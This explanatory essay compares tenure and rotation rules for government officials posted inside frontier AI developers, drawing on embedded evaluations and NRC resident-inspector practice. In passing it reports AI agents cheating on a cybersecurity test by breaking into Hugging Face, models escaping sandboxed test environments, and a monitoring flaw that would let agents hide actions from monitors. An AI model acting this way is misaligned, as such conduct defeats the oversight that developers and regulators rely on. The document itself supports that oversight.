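# How long government safety staff should stay inside AI developers: tenure, rotation and incentives

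## What is a government posting inside an AI developer?

In a government posting inside an AI developer, a public official works for a period inside one company that builds AI systems while staying on the government's payroll and reporting to the government. The relevant companies are the frontier developers, the few that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nuclear regulators already keep inspectors at power plants on these terms, and some bank supervisors keep examiners inside the largest banks. As of early December 2026, no government has announced a standing posting at a frontier AI developer.

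Government postings inside AI developers are closer to practice than they were a year ago. During 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic's Claude models got out of test environments that should have had no internet access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that both developers have promised to let outside experts work inside them. Those experts will come from private organisations. A government that wanted to post its own officials there would need either legal authority or the developer's consent, and it would have to decide how long each official stays before being replaced. The length of stay affects what officials see and whether they still find any of it odd.

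### What a posting is not

In a government posting inside an AI developer, an official spends their ordinary working days at the firm but is employed by the government and writes reports for it. Having a desk in the building is not enough. Several other arrangements look similar but don't meet these conditions.

A visiting inspector comes with a set of questions and stays for days or perhaps weeks. The firm has usually had time to prepare, and the inspector sees how things stood that week. A posted official is also there on ordinary days, such as when a team drops a test because the release is late. A resident inspector is the fullest case of a posting, since the site is his or her normal workplace. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported that Britain's 2026 budget put £40 million into a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents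 go rogue. If the unit's staff ever enter a developer's offices, they will presumably be visitors who come after an incident.

Remote model testing is most of what governments do with frontier developers today. The developer gives officials access to a model, often before release, and they test it on dangerous tasks such as breaking into computer systems. They can work from their own offices without meeting anyone who trained the model. They learn a good deal about the model but much less about the company, such as whether staff read the warnings from their own monitoring or whether a stronger model is already being used for internal projects. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay for the think tank GovAI, Peter Wills argues that officials with a right to information could find out about unpublished capability gains and monitor the developer's own use of AI tools.

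An official on secondment works for the AI developer. A company manager sets the official's tasks, and the findings go first to the company, though the badge, desk and meetings may all be the same as on a posting. A secondment can be a good way to train people, but it isn't oversight. Staff exchanges between governments differ even more from a posting, because they don't place anyone inside a developer. Britain and Australia opened the way to such exchanges between their AI institutes in May 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

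Third-party evaluators, non-government organisations that assess a developer's models or safety practices, are the hardest to distinguish from government postings. In an embedded assessment, the evaluator gets access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. Anthropic has named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, and Tom's Guide notes that the two companies already run a joint business group. An evaluator on those terms might well see more than a government official would. But developers can limit evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). A posting under a voluntary agreement partly shares this weakness because the developer can withdraw, though the official does not depend on the developer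 for future contracts.

### Access, understanding and influence

Wills describes supervision, the style of regulation that developed around banks, as a combination of powers to gather information and discretion about how to act on it. Someone has to make sense of the information before acting on it, and that step depends most clearly on how long they have been in the post. A posting should therefore be judged on three outcomes: access, understanding and influence.

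Access is what the firm shows the official. Under Wills's model, this would include internal documents, meetings, interviews with employees at all levels, and further data on request. Small differences in access can matter a lot. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Someone who checks only the final booking may find it correct and miss a huge mistake that appears in the full record of the agent's steps.

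The full record is of little use, though, to an official who cannot tell which steps are normal for that agent. Understanding is the official's ability to interpret the material. It includes technical skill and a lot of dull local knowledge, such as which dashboards people actually watch, whose sign-off counts, and what last year's version of the same report contained.

An official's influence over the developer depends on their legal powers. In Wills's account, a supervisor might start with informal guidance, then require changes in business practice or delay a launch, and in extreme cases revoke a licence. The stronger measures need a statute. Wills proposes a law that would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Without such a law, an official can only try to persuade the developer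 and report to the government, which decides what to do with the reports.

Access is easier to measure than influence. An official can log every request and refusal, but a developer that fixes a fault the week after an official mentions it may have planned the fix already. An official can also have one outcome without another. Some may sit in every meeting and follow very little, while others understand the work well but advise people who have no obligation to listen. More time at a firm should improve understanding, at least for a while. Its effect on access and influence is less certain, since staff may confide more in an official they have known for years, but the official may become more reluctant to upset them.

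### Newcomers and veterans

Suppose a developer's safety report on a new model lists 37 tests, and the model passes all of them. An official in her second week sees no problem, but one in his second year remembers that the last report had 40 tests and asks what happened to the other three. The team also reruns failed tests until the model passes. The newcomer asks why only the last run counts, but the longer-serving official no longer records the reruns he sees, because engineers told him long ago that first runs are unreliable and this seemed reasonable.

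The basic trade-off in deciding how long officials should stay is that they notice more with experience, but may also begin to excuse things they would have questioned as newcomers.

The veteran may have experienced what is usually called cultural capture, an official's gradual adoption of the firm's values and assumptions. It can happen without a bribe or the promise of a job. The official spends every day with clever people who explain things patiently, picks up their vocabulary, and comes to share their sense of which problems are real. Wills counts too much deference to industry as a weak form of regulatory capture, the broader term for regulators who end up serving the firms they oversee. Cultural capture may be harder to resist in AI than in older industries because there is no settled measure of how safe a model is, so an official who disagrees with everyone else in the room has less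 evidence to cite.

This is awkward to manage because capture and expertise can look the same from outside. Both produce an official who raises fewer objections. A head office that sees only the falling number of objections cannot tell whether the veteran learned from data the engineers showed him on unreliable first runs, or picked up a habit because they spoke with confidence.

The revolving door, meaning the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it oversees, affects an official's interests more than their outlook. An official who hopes to join the developer soon has a reason to be agreeable to it, and Wills thinks the danger of deference is greatest where firms can pay far more than the public sector. Former developer staff who join a government body bring knowledge that an outsider would need a long time to acquire, but they may also bring old loyalties.

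### What a tenure rule has to settle

Tenure is the time an official has spent at one firm, and rotation is the planned replacement of officials, usually by moving them to another firm or back to headquarters.

The tour length is the time an official expects to spend at a firm. The tour limit is the longest time the rules allow, which can exceed the tour length. For example, a government could plan on two-year tours but allow an extension to three years when a major release is close.

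A limit on time at one firm means little unless the rule also sets a minimum gap before the official may return there. Otherwise the official could spend a month at headquarters and then begin a new full term at the same firm. A long gap is awkward in an industry with so few firms. With five developers and two-year tours, an official who rotated through all of them would return to the first after eight years, all spent at other AI developers. If the five share the same assumptions, moving between them may do little against cultural capture.

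Overlap is the time that predecessor and successor spend at the firm together. Without it, the successor gets only the files and perhaps a list of names. If tours last 24 months and overlap by three, a new official arrives every 21 months and the government pays two people for three of those months, which adds about a seventh to the salary bill.

The cooling-off period is the time after leaving a post during which an official may not work for a firm he or she oversaw. It is meant to limit the revolving door, while the tour limit and the gap are meant to limit cultural capture. These choices affect one another. For example, with a one-year tour and a three-year cooling-off period, a skilled engineer would have to rule out a well-paid employer for three years in return for one year's work, so the government might struggle to find anyone to post.

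### AISI and CAISSI

If Britain or the United States posted officials to AI developers, those officials would most likely come from one of two bodies that already test frontier models.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in November 2023, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has over 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It studies cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse, and risks from autonomous systems, according to a government answer to the House of Lords in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised it an additional £120 million in October 2026.

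AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. It relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, and changing that would take legislation. Ministers have not seemed eager to legislate. When a parliamentarian asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop dangerous systems, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that Britain prefers to regulate the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, and that AISI's role is to build evidence for government decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, took a more urgent tone on 30 November, when he warned of AI that improves itself without human control. He still asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's evaluations, but did not announce a power to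 compel them (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

The American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was later called CAISI, until autumn 2026. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's according to the Associated Press. Its remit, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and run unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems.

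By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments and had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware). It had no permanent legal standing. Some lawmakers had drafted bills to provide it, but none had passed. The centre has since stopped publishing its research, amid changes of leadership and a new informal reporting line to the White House.

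Neither AISI nor CAISI has publicly reported stationing staff inside a developer. Both describe their work as testing and research, though either could have an undisclosed posting.

The voluntary basis of these arrangements matters for any plan to start a posting. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to hold new models back from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access came back after 17 days, although ministers never confirmed any wider loss of it. Narayan said in October that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A decision in Washington could similarly end a British official's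 three-year tour at an American developer, even if neither the official nor the developer wanted it to end.

Money would limit the American version sooner. Two officials at each of the five developers, at an assumed $300,000 a year each for pay and overheads, would cost $3 million a year, close to a third of CAISI's total funding.

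## How long have outsiders stayed inside AI developers so far?

The longest completed stay by outsiders inside a frontier developer, among those with published dates, lasted about three weeks. The outsiders who have worked inside these companies came from private research organisations, not governments. The developer invited them, agreed with them what they would examine, and was free not to invite them back.

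Their experience still bears on government postings, because an official would also arrive knowing little about the developer's software, need a company laptop and perhaps an escort, and rely on engineers to explain how the systems fit together. A statute could require the developer to give an official access, but the official would still have to learn the systems. The stays so far are useful evidence of how much a capable outsider can do in days or weeks, but they are too short to provide evidence about cultural capture, which presumably takes more than three weeks to set in.

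### Three short stays

Most outside evaluators still test models remotely and usually have to hurry. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with its Astra model, but SecureBio got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

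In March 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit, sent one staff member into Anthropic for three weeks to red-team part of the software that monitors the company's internal AI agents, according to METR's blog. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, call this exercise the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

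The METR researcher found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is probably the best evidence so far that being inside makes a difference. But in three weeks the researcher covered only some of the monitoring. METR does not mention any test of what happens after a monitor flags something, such as whether a person looks at the flag in time, and three weeks was apparently too short for one person to check this. METR and Anthropic made only tentative plans for a follow-up.

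METR went into OpenAI twice that summer, both times with Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. One engagement, a pilot review of OpenAI's agent monitoring, ran from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher, and that the two could use OpenAI's internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.

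OpenAI later told both organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI was also expanding the monitoring system while they worked, so their findings apply to the system as it was on the day the exercise began, or earlier. The two researchers left in August and had to rely on OpenAI's account of the changes. An official who was still there in September could have tested the patches and examined the expanded system.

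The second engagement followed the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days on site investigating how OpenAI's agents had behaved. They spent six, after early drafts of their report left questions open and OpenAI agreed to two more visits. The material included roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, according to Charnock and colleagues. This was too much to read in six days, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents. The agents were often unreliable, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in model usage fees.

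The investigators needed more time than they had planned for, and realized this only after they had started writing. But they also could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and another month on site would not have changed that. A longer stay helps most when outsiders already have the access they need but too little time to use it.

### Anthropic's promise of "ongoing access"

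In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting an external review team with "ongoing access". The team would have desks in the company's offices, company laptops, and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors. This is the closest arrangement to residence that any developer has announced.

Accenture will do the first of this work through Faculty, its specialist AI business. It includes red-teaming models, testing their safeguards and assessing whether they behave as their developers intended (alignment). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says evaluators will see models during training and the decisions about how to build and deploy them, but that many details of how embedded evaluation will work are unsettled.

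Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, which suggests that they expect the work to last. But the budget doesn't show how long any one evaluator will stay. Accenture could keep a team at Anthropic permanently and change its members every six months. A government's announcement of a "permanent presence" at a developer would be similarly ambiguous, because the post could be permanent even if each official stayed only briefly.

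Other evaluators may soon join Accenture inside Anthropic. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the deal is non-exclusive and that Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic is in talks with METR about taking part at METR's own expense. Tom's Guide reported in October that METR was also investigating the incidents in which Claude models got out of their test environments. In principle, having several evaluators with staggered stays would make rotation easier, because one team could leave without taking all the outsiders' knowledge of the company with it.

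### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered Amodei with his own promise to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire.

Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have the largest team with a published size. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months, according to the newsletter thezvi. They will assess four claims about subversion, which here means a model covertly working against its developers' intentions:

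- OpenAI's training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them internally.
- If a model did reason its way towards subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

Apollo plans two reports, the first on training and the second on the other three claims, and each will list the questions Apollo could not assess. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the agreement restricts Apollo to particular claims, models and periods, and that Apollo has not said when it will start. Even if the team had started on the day of the announcement, it would not finish before mid-March 2027.

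Apollo's assessment will take about 100 person-weeks if all six people work full time for the four months. METR's stay at Anthropic took three person-weeks, and the summer pilot at OpenAI took about six. Apollo's will therefore be by far the largest test of what outsiders can learn with more time, although four months is still short for a government posting.

Transluce, a research non-profit, has six weeks to examine the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models after their main training. The two organizations intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would see more models and learn how test results affect release decisions. It makes sense for a company to show more to people it has already worked with, but this means that a first visit, however long, may be a poor guide to what a returning evaluator would see. The prospect of seeing more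 also gives the evaluator a reason to want to be invited back.

OpenAI's description of the other two agreements gives the subjects of the work but no dates. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries things and gets rewarded for success. METR and OpenAI have yet to agree on the scope of a second assessment, which will cover monitoring. Goodfire will send specialists in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, to help monitor and debug training. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a secondment than to oversight.

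Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think these agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. Most of their complaints concern whom the assessors may talk to and what they may read, but length is also in dispute. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom thezvi quotes, understood Altman to have committed the company to continued access, which four months does not provide. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company describes the November agreements as a first phase, with further embedded engagements to follow.

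Both positions could be right. A pilot has to end so that people can learn from it, and OpenAI may well extend these pilots. But OpenAI decides whether to extend them, and the assessors know this while they write their reports.

### Fixed, flexible or continuous

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, compare three ways of setting the length of an embedded assessment.

A fixed assessment ends on an agreed date, so both sides can plan around it, and a developer may agree more readily to three weeks than to an open-ended stay. But someone has to choose the date before the evaluators understand the systems. The evaluators may then run out of time, or avoid following an unexpected lead because it would delay the work they had promised. The Hugging Face investigation began as a fixed assessment, and it would have ended after two days if OpenAI had refused the extra visits.

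A flexible assessment ends when the evaluators have met criteria that both sides set in advance, such as completing a list of tests or answering each question to an agreed level of confidence. This gives the evaluators time to debug and rerun tests, but neither side can predict the cost, and they may disagree about when the evidence is sufficient. Charnock and colleagues suggest a maximum length, or a rule that both sides must consent to an extension. The second option would let a developer that wants the work to stop refuse an extension.

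Under a continuous assessment, evaluators keep a long-term presence at the developer. Charnock and colleagues favour this option, mainly because developers change quickly. Between visits, a company may put a new model to work internally, give it more tools and change the monitoring, so an accurate report on last quarter's monitoring could be of little use. Evaluators who stay can also start on an incident without first negotiating access, and can follow a repair until they know that it works. Otherwise, repairs can go unverified, as the patches at OpenAI did.

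Continuous presence costs more. The developer has to host people all year, and the evaluators have to find them in a field that one estimate quoted by NPR puts at a few dozen organisations worldwide. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the expense would be hard to justify at a developer whose systems changed slowly, but they expect few such cases. Where continuous work isn't yet possible, they would accept periodic reviews of flexible length, with extra visits after serious incidents.

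They also concede that long-term proximity could threaten the evaluators' independence, and they propose that colleagues outside the developer periodically review the findings. Government staff at headquarters could do the same, but they could not question anything that the embedded official, like the veteran with the reruns, had stopped writing down.

They also suggest rotating evaluators "between successive reviews", along with cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Rotation between reviews makes sense for fixed and flexible assessments, because the team can change when an assessment ends. A continuous assessment has no end, so somebody would have to pick an interval, and they don't offer one in their discussion of duration and independence.

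The case for continuous presence is only partly a case for long tenure. Some of the benefits come from keeping the post filled, even if the person in it changes every year. There are no gaps between visits and no new contract to negotiate after each incident. Other benefits depend on the same people staying, especially their knowledge of the developer's systems and their memory of what it promised to repair. Rotation reduces only this second group of benefits. The size of the loss depends on how long a newcomer takes to become useful, and the engagements so far give only a rough idea of that. One skilled person found important faults within three weeks, on a narrow part of one company's systems.

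Charnock and colleagues note that embedded evaluators could in theory work remotely, as some employees do, but expect those on site to pick up more context and handle sensitive systems more securely. Working partly on site might be a useful compromise for a government. An official could follow one developer for years while spending only some of that time in its offices, and so have less daily contact with people whose habits they might adopt.

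### Proposals for officials

Among proposals for government oversight of AI, only Peter Wills's gives a figure for tenure. His paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), lists rotating supervisors between institutions "at least every five years" as one measure against capture, so that they bring fresh eyes. The figure comes from bank supervision. His other measures include cooling-off periods of several years, more horizontal reviews (examinations of one issue across several firms at once), overlapping agencies, and an official devil's advocate.

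In August 2026, the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a more detailed plan for the United States, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It would give each covered developer a dedicated government oversight team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks. The team would examine the developer's safety practices while other federal staff tested its models. Private verifiers might later take over some of the work, but the government would always keep a share so that its own examiners stayed competent. ARI's description of the team does not specify how long its members would serve. The scheme would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Under Wills's five-year limit, each post would have two holders in that time if everyone served the full term.

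Illinois legislators took a different approach in SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with the measure. Requiring an audit every year doesn't determine how long the auditors stay.

The table sets these engagements and proposals side by side.

| Engagement or proposal | Host | Staff | Duration | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
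| METR, agent monitoring | Anthropic | One | Three weeks | Finished, March 2026 |
| METR and Redwood, agent monitoring | OpenAI | Two | 21 July to 11 August | Finished, August 2026 |
| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI | Small team | Six days on site (two planned) | Finished, August 2026 |
| Accenture, through Faculty | Anthropic | Not stated | "Ongoing access" | Announced September 2026; details unsettled |
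| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six | Four months | Agreed November 2026; no start date given |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Not stated | Six weeks, then about eight more | First part agreed; second intended for early 2027 |
| METR, reinforcement learning run | OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Agreed November 2026 |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Agreed November 2026 |
| Charnock and colleagues | Frontier developers | Third-party evaluators | Continuous | Proposal, September 2026 |
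| Wills | Frontier developers | Government supervisors | Five years at most with one firm | Proposal, 2025 |
| ARI | Each covered developer | Government oversight team | Standing team; no tour length given | Proposal, August 2026 |

Wills's limit is more than ten times as long as any stay with a fixed length in the table. It is also long compared with how far ahead anyone in the industry can plan. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators ask a developer's alignment researchers whether their current techniques will still be reliable in three, six and twelve months. An official on a five-year tour might have to relearn the technical side of the job several times, even if the people and the office politics stayed familiar. It isn't clear whether this favors shorter or longer tours. If technical knowledge goes out of date within a year or so, the government loses less of it when an official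 moves on, which favors shorter tours. But an official who had watched each change might be the only person outside the company who remembered the earlier safeguards.

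## How long do inspectors stay at nuclear plants, airlines and slaughterhouses?

A nuclear inspector in the United States can now spend up to ten years at the same power plant, twice the limit Wills proposes for AI supervisors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's reactors, has kept inspectors at plants since 1978 and lengthened their permitted stay twice. It approved the latest increase, from seven years to ten, in September 2025 because it was struggling to fill the posts. This reason doesn't address whether inspectors still see a plant clearly in their ninth year.

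### What a resident inspector does

Before 1978, NRC inspectors visited reactors from regional offices. That year the agency created the resident inspector programme to improve its inspections (NRC, 1997). The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 strengthened the case for having an inspector at every plant.

Each site has at least two resident inspectors, who work full time from an office there, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector*. A site with three reactors normally has three. Under the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the part of its inspection manual that covers most of the job, residents are supposed to spend more time watching work than reading about it. In an ordinary week they walk through the plant, observe operators and maintenance crews, and check whether the condition of equipment matches the paperwork. They can inspect only a small sample, so they choose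 the items that matter most for safety. When something breaks, they are usually the first officials to assess it.

At least one resident inspector, or a qualified stand-in, should be at the site every working day, and the NRC doesn't want a gap of more than three working days. Inspectors also have to work a combined total of at least 50 hours a year at each site on nights, weekends and holidays. They are supposed to vary these hours so that the plant can't predict them. The purpose is to check that crews follow the same standards during these hours as they do when managers are around.

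Residents report to a manager in one of the NRC's regional offices, who should talk to them several times a week. The manager oversees decisions about how serious a finding is and whether to take enforcement action, so a resident's influence over the plant depends partly on persuading someone who works off site.

The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* requires managers to make sure that inspectors do not track or chart minor issues. Inspectors pass these to the plant's owner, who is expected to look for patterns, though inspectors may include some in a review of trends every six months. This presumably keeps inspectors focused on serious matters. But it leaves the company to do most of the work of noticing when small issues add up, which is one of the main benefits of keeping an inspector at a plant for a long time.

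### From five years to ten

The NRC worried early on that resident inspectors would lose their objectivity, so it planned to move them at least every five years. GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*, an early report by Congress's audit office, explains why the agency had not yet enforced the plan. Federal allowances did not cover the full cost of moving, so inspectors would have to pay an average of $7,700 per move, and the NRC feared that many would resign.

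By 1997 the five-year limit was in force. NRC staff thought it had probably helped to keep residents objective, but they were already preparing to try a seven-year limit and wanted to assess how the extra time affected the programme. Their stated aim was to balance objectivity and experience. The seven-year limit took effect in 1998 and lasted 27 years.

The argument in 2025 was mostly about where inspectors live. In a written vote, Commissioner Christopher Hanson supported the ten-year limit because, he wrote, resident inspectors settle in the communities around their plants, and having to move at least every seven years made the posts hard to fill and keep filled (Hanson, 2025, *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*). Nuclear plants are often far apart, so a new posting can mean a new school for the children and a new job for a spouse.

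*Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records that the Commission, besides deciding on the limit, opened the job to people with a background in the physical sciences as well as to engineers. The Commission also told staff to make it standard practice to let resident inspectors work from home full time for up to three years after a tour ends, so that they need not move immediately. An inspector could therefore live in the same town for thirteen years.

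According to Safford, the Commission also instructed staff to assess later how the changes affect recruitment and retention, but the instruction doesn't mention objectivity. The NRC (2024) already records why residents leave and how many days their posts stand empty, so it should be able to tell whether a ten-year limit helps with staffing. It may never find out whether the limit also makes inspectors more lenient unless it decides to study that too.

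The new limit came into effect in the inspection manual on 1 July 2026, next to several other rules about tenure:

| Question | NRC rule for reactor sites |
|---|---|
| Longest stay at one site | Ten years, including time before and after a promotion there |
| Shortest stay after relocating | Normally four years |
| Gap before returning to the same site | At least four years in other assignments, and even then not the normal practice |
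| Early arrival of a successor | Up to 12 months before the outgoing inspector's tour ends |

The four-year minimum matters as much as the maximum for the trade-off between experience and capture, though it gets less attention. Without it, the agency could move an inspector who had only just learned how the plant works. The minimum presumably also spares families from frequent moves. Senior officials can make exceptions, and inspectors can leave early for a promotion or by choice.

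The rule on returning could allow an inspector to spend ten years at a plant, four years elsewhere and ten more at the first plant, or 20 years out of 24. A regional administrator who wants to send someone back has to write down the reasons and consider, among other things, whether the plant's senior managers have changed since the inspector left. That test seems sensible, because much of cultural capture depends on ties to particular people, and an inspector who returns to a new management team has fewer of them.

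The NRC's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, received a complaint about one such case. An inspector had finished a tour at one plant, worked for several years as an NRC engineer on matters involving the plant's owner, and then become a resident inspector at a neighbouring plant with the same owner. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found no breach of policy, but it found the guidance inconsistent. A 2024 revision had allowed senior managers to approve repeat tours at the same plant with no assignment in between, but left the seven-year limit on a single tour unchanged. Such inconsistency can make inspectors appear to have a conflict of interest even when they don't.

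Under the 2026 rules, a move to a neighbouring plant counts as a completely new assignment only if the inspector will deal with a different company. This is a useful precedent for AI developers because they have several offices, and a limit that applied to a single building would let an official move to another office and keep dealing with the same company.

### How the NRC tries to keep residents objective

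The NRC defines objectivity as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism" towards the company, so an inspector who has come to dislike the plant's managers is also a problem. Years of arguing with the same managers could easily make an inspector unfair to them, a risk that discussions of capture tend to leave out.

Some rules concern inspectors' private lives. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* (2022) discourages resident inspectors from joining social activities that involve plant employees, and requires them to tell managers about any relationship they had with plant staff or contractors before they arrived. These rules are probably hard to follow in a small town where the plant is the largest employer.

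Resident inspectors must also spend at least one week a year inspecting another site, which gives them something to compare their own plant with. A week is short, but it may be enough to notice that the other plant repairs a kind of leak that everyone at their own plant has learned to ignore.

Managers should also observe each resident inspector at work at least once a year and assess the inspector's objectivity in the annual performance review. They ask, for example, whether the inspector verifies what the company says and has given regional managers a balanced account of the plant. More senior regional officials should visit each site about every two years.

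During these visits the manager walks through the plant and compares it with the inspector's reports. The manager might see something that the inspector has stopped writing down. This check doesn't require moving the inspector, and it probably makes a ten-year tour less risky.

Managers also ask the plant's staff what they think of the inspectors. Their comments can reveal an inspector who is rude or keeps getting the facts wrong, but they are less likely to reveal a lenient one, since the company has no reason to complain about leniency. Giving these comments much weight in performance reviews would reward inspectors for being agreeable.

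### The hole at Davis-Besse

In 2002 the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio turned out to have a hole in the lid of its reactor vessel. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the hole measured four inches by five and was six inches deep, going through the carbon steel to the stainless-steel liner. The reactor's cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid, left deposits on top, and eaten away the steel.

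The corrosion developed gradually. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer who campaigned on reactor safety, told Ideastream (2002) that by 1998 the crystals on the vessel were so thick that workers could not see the metal underneath. In the same programme, an NRC official described plant staff using crowbars to break deposits off. An NRC team also found that signs of corrosion had been present since at least 1998, and that the owner, FirstEnergy, had missed several chances to identify the problem.

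The NRC also missed a chance to act about two years before anyone found the hole. GAO's *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Plant* (2004) includes a picture that plant staff showed to a resident inspector during the refuelling shutdown of 2000, with rust and boric acid visible on the lid. Nobody at the NRC drew the right conclusion from the picture and made the company act.

Official reviews mostly blamed poor use of information. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a US Energy Department summary, calls the episode preventable and lists the three causes that the NRC's own task force identified. The NRC, the owner and the industry had not followed up properly on relevant experience at other plants. The owner had not made sure that safety problems got enough attention. The NRC had not put together what it knew, or could have known, when it assessed the plant. The task force did not list having too few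 residents, or residents who had grown too close to the company, among these causes.

Inexperience with this kind of corrosion, rather than with the plant, comes closer to an explanation. Only two similar cases had occurred before, both in 1987, so an inspector could have spent an entire career at Davis-Besse without learning there what boric acid might do to the lid. Somebody had to bring that knowledge in from elsewhere. The task force's recommendations included training inspectors to recognise the signs of leaking coolant, according to the NRC.

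The recommendations also hint that familiarity was a problem. The task force wanted the NRC to train managers and staff to maintain "a questioning attitude", and to have inspectors examine problems that a plant had long left unresolved or repairs that it kept postponing. People get used to problems and delays like these. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* records that the task force made 51 recommendations and that senior managers endorsed all but two.

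The inspector general looked separately at what the NRC did during the 2000 shutdown. In *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S*, Collins (2004) accepted on the agency's behalf that it needed to get better at identifying such problems. Bell (2004), in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, noted that the same reply described an "institutional failure". That phrase puts the responsibility on the agency as a whole, which seems right if a resident inspector saw the rust but its significance got lost between the plant and headquarters.

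A different tour limit probably would not have prevented this. About four years passed between the first known signs and the discovery of the hole, so neither a five-year nor a seven-year limit would have guaranteed a change of inspector during that period. A newcomer in 1999 might have asked why the lid had so much white crust, or might have assumed it was normal. An inspector who had been there since before 1998 could have noticed it getting worse. Knowing about the cases from 1987 would have helped either inspector.

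### Fewer inspection hours

Resident inspectors are about to matter more, because the NRC is cutting the total amount of inspection. In February 2026 its senior staff official, Michael King, asked the commissioners to approve changes that, with others already agreed, would reduce direct inspection by 38 percent from 2,012 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) calls this the largest change since the current system began in 2000. The Commission has since adopted the new approach, according to *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change* by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group. The institute says more than 1,200 hours a year will remain.

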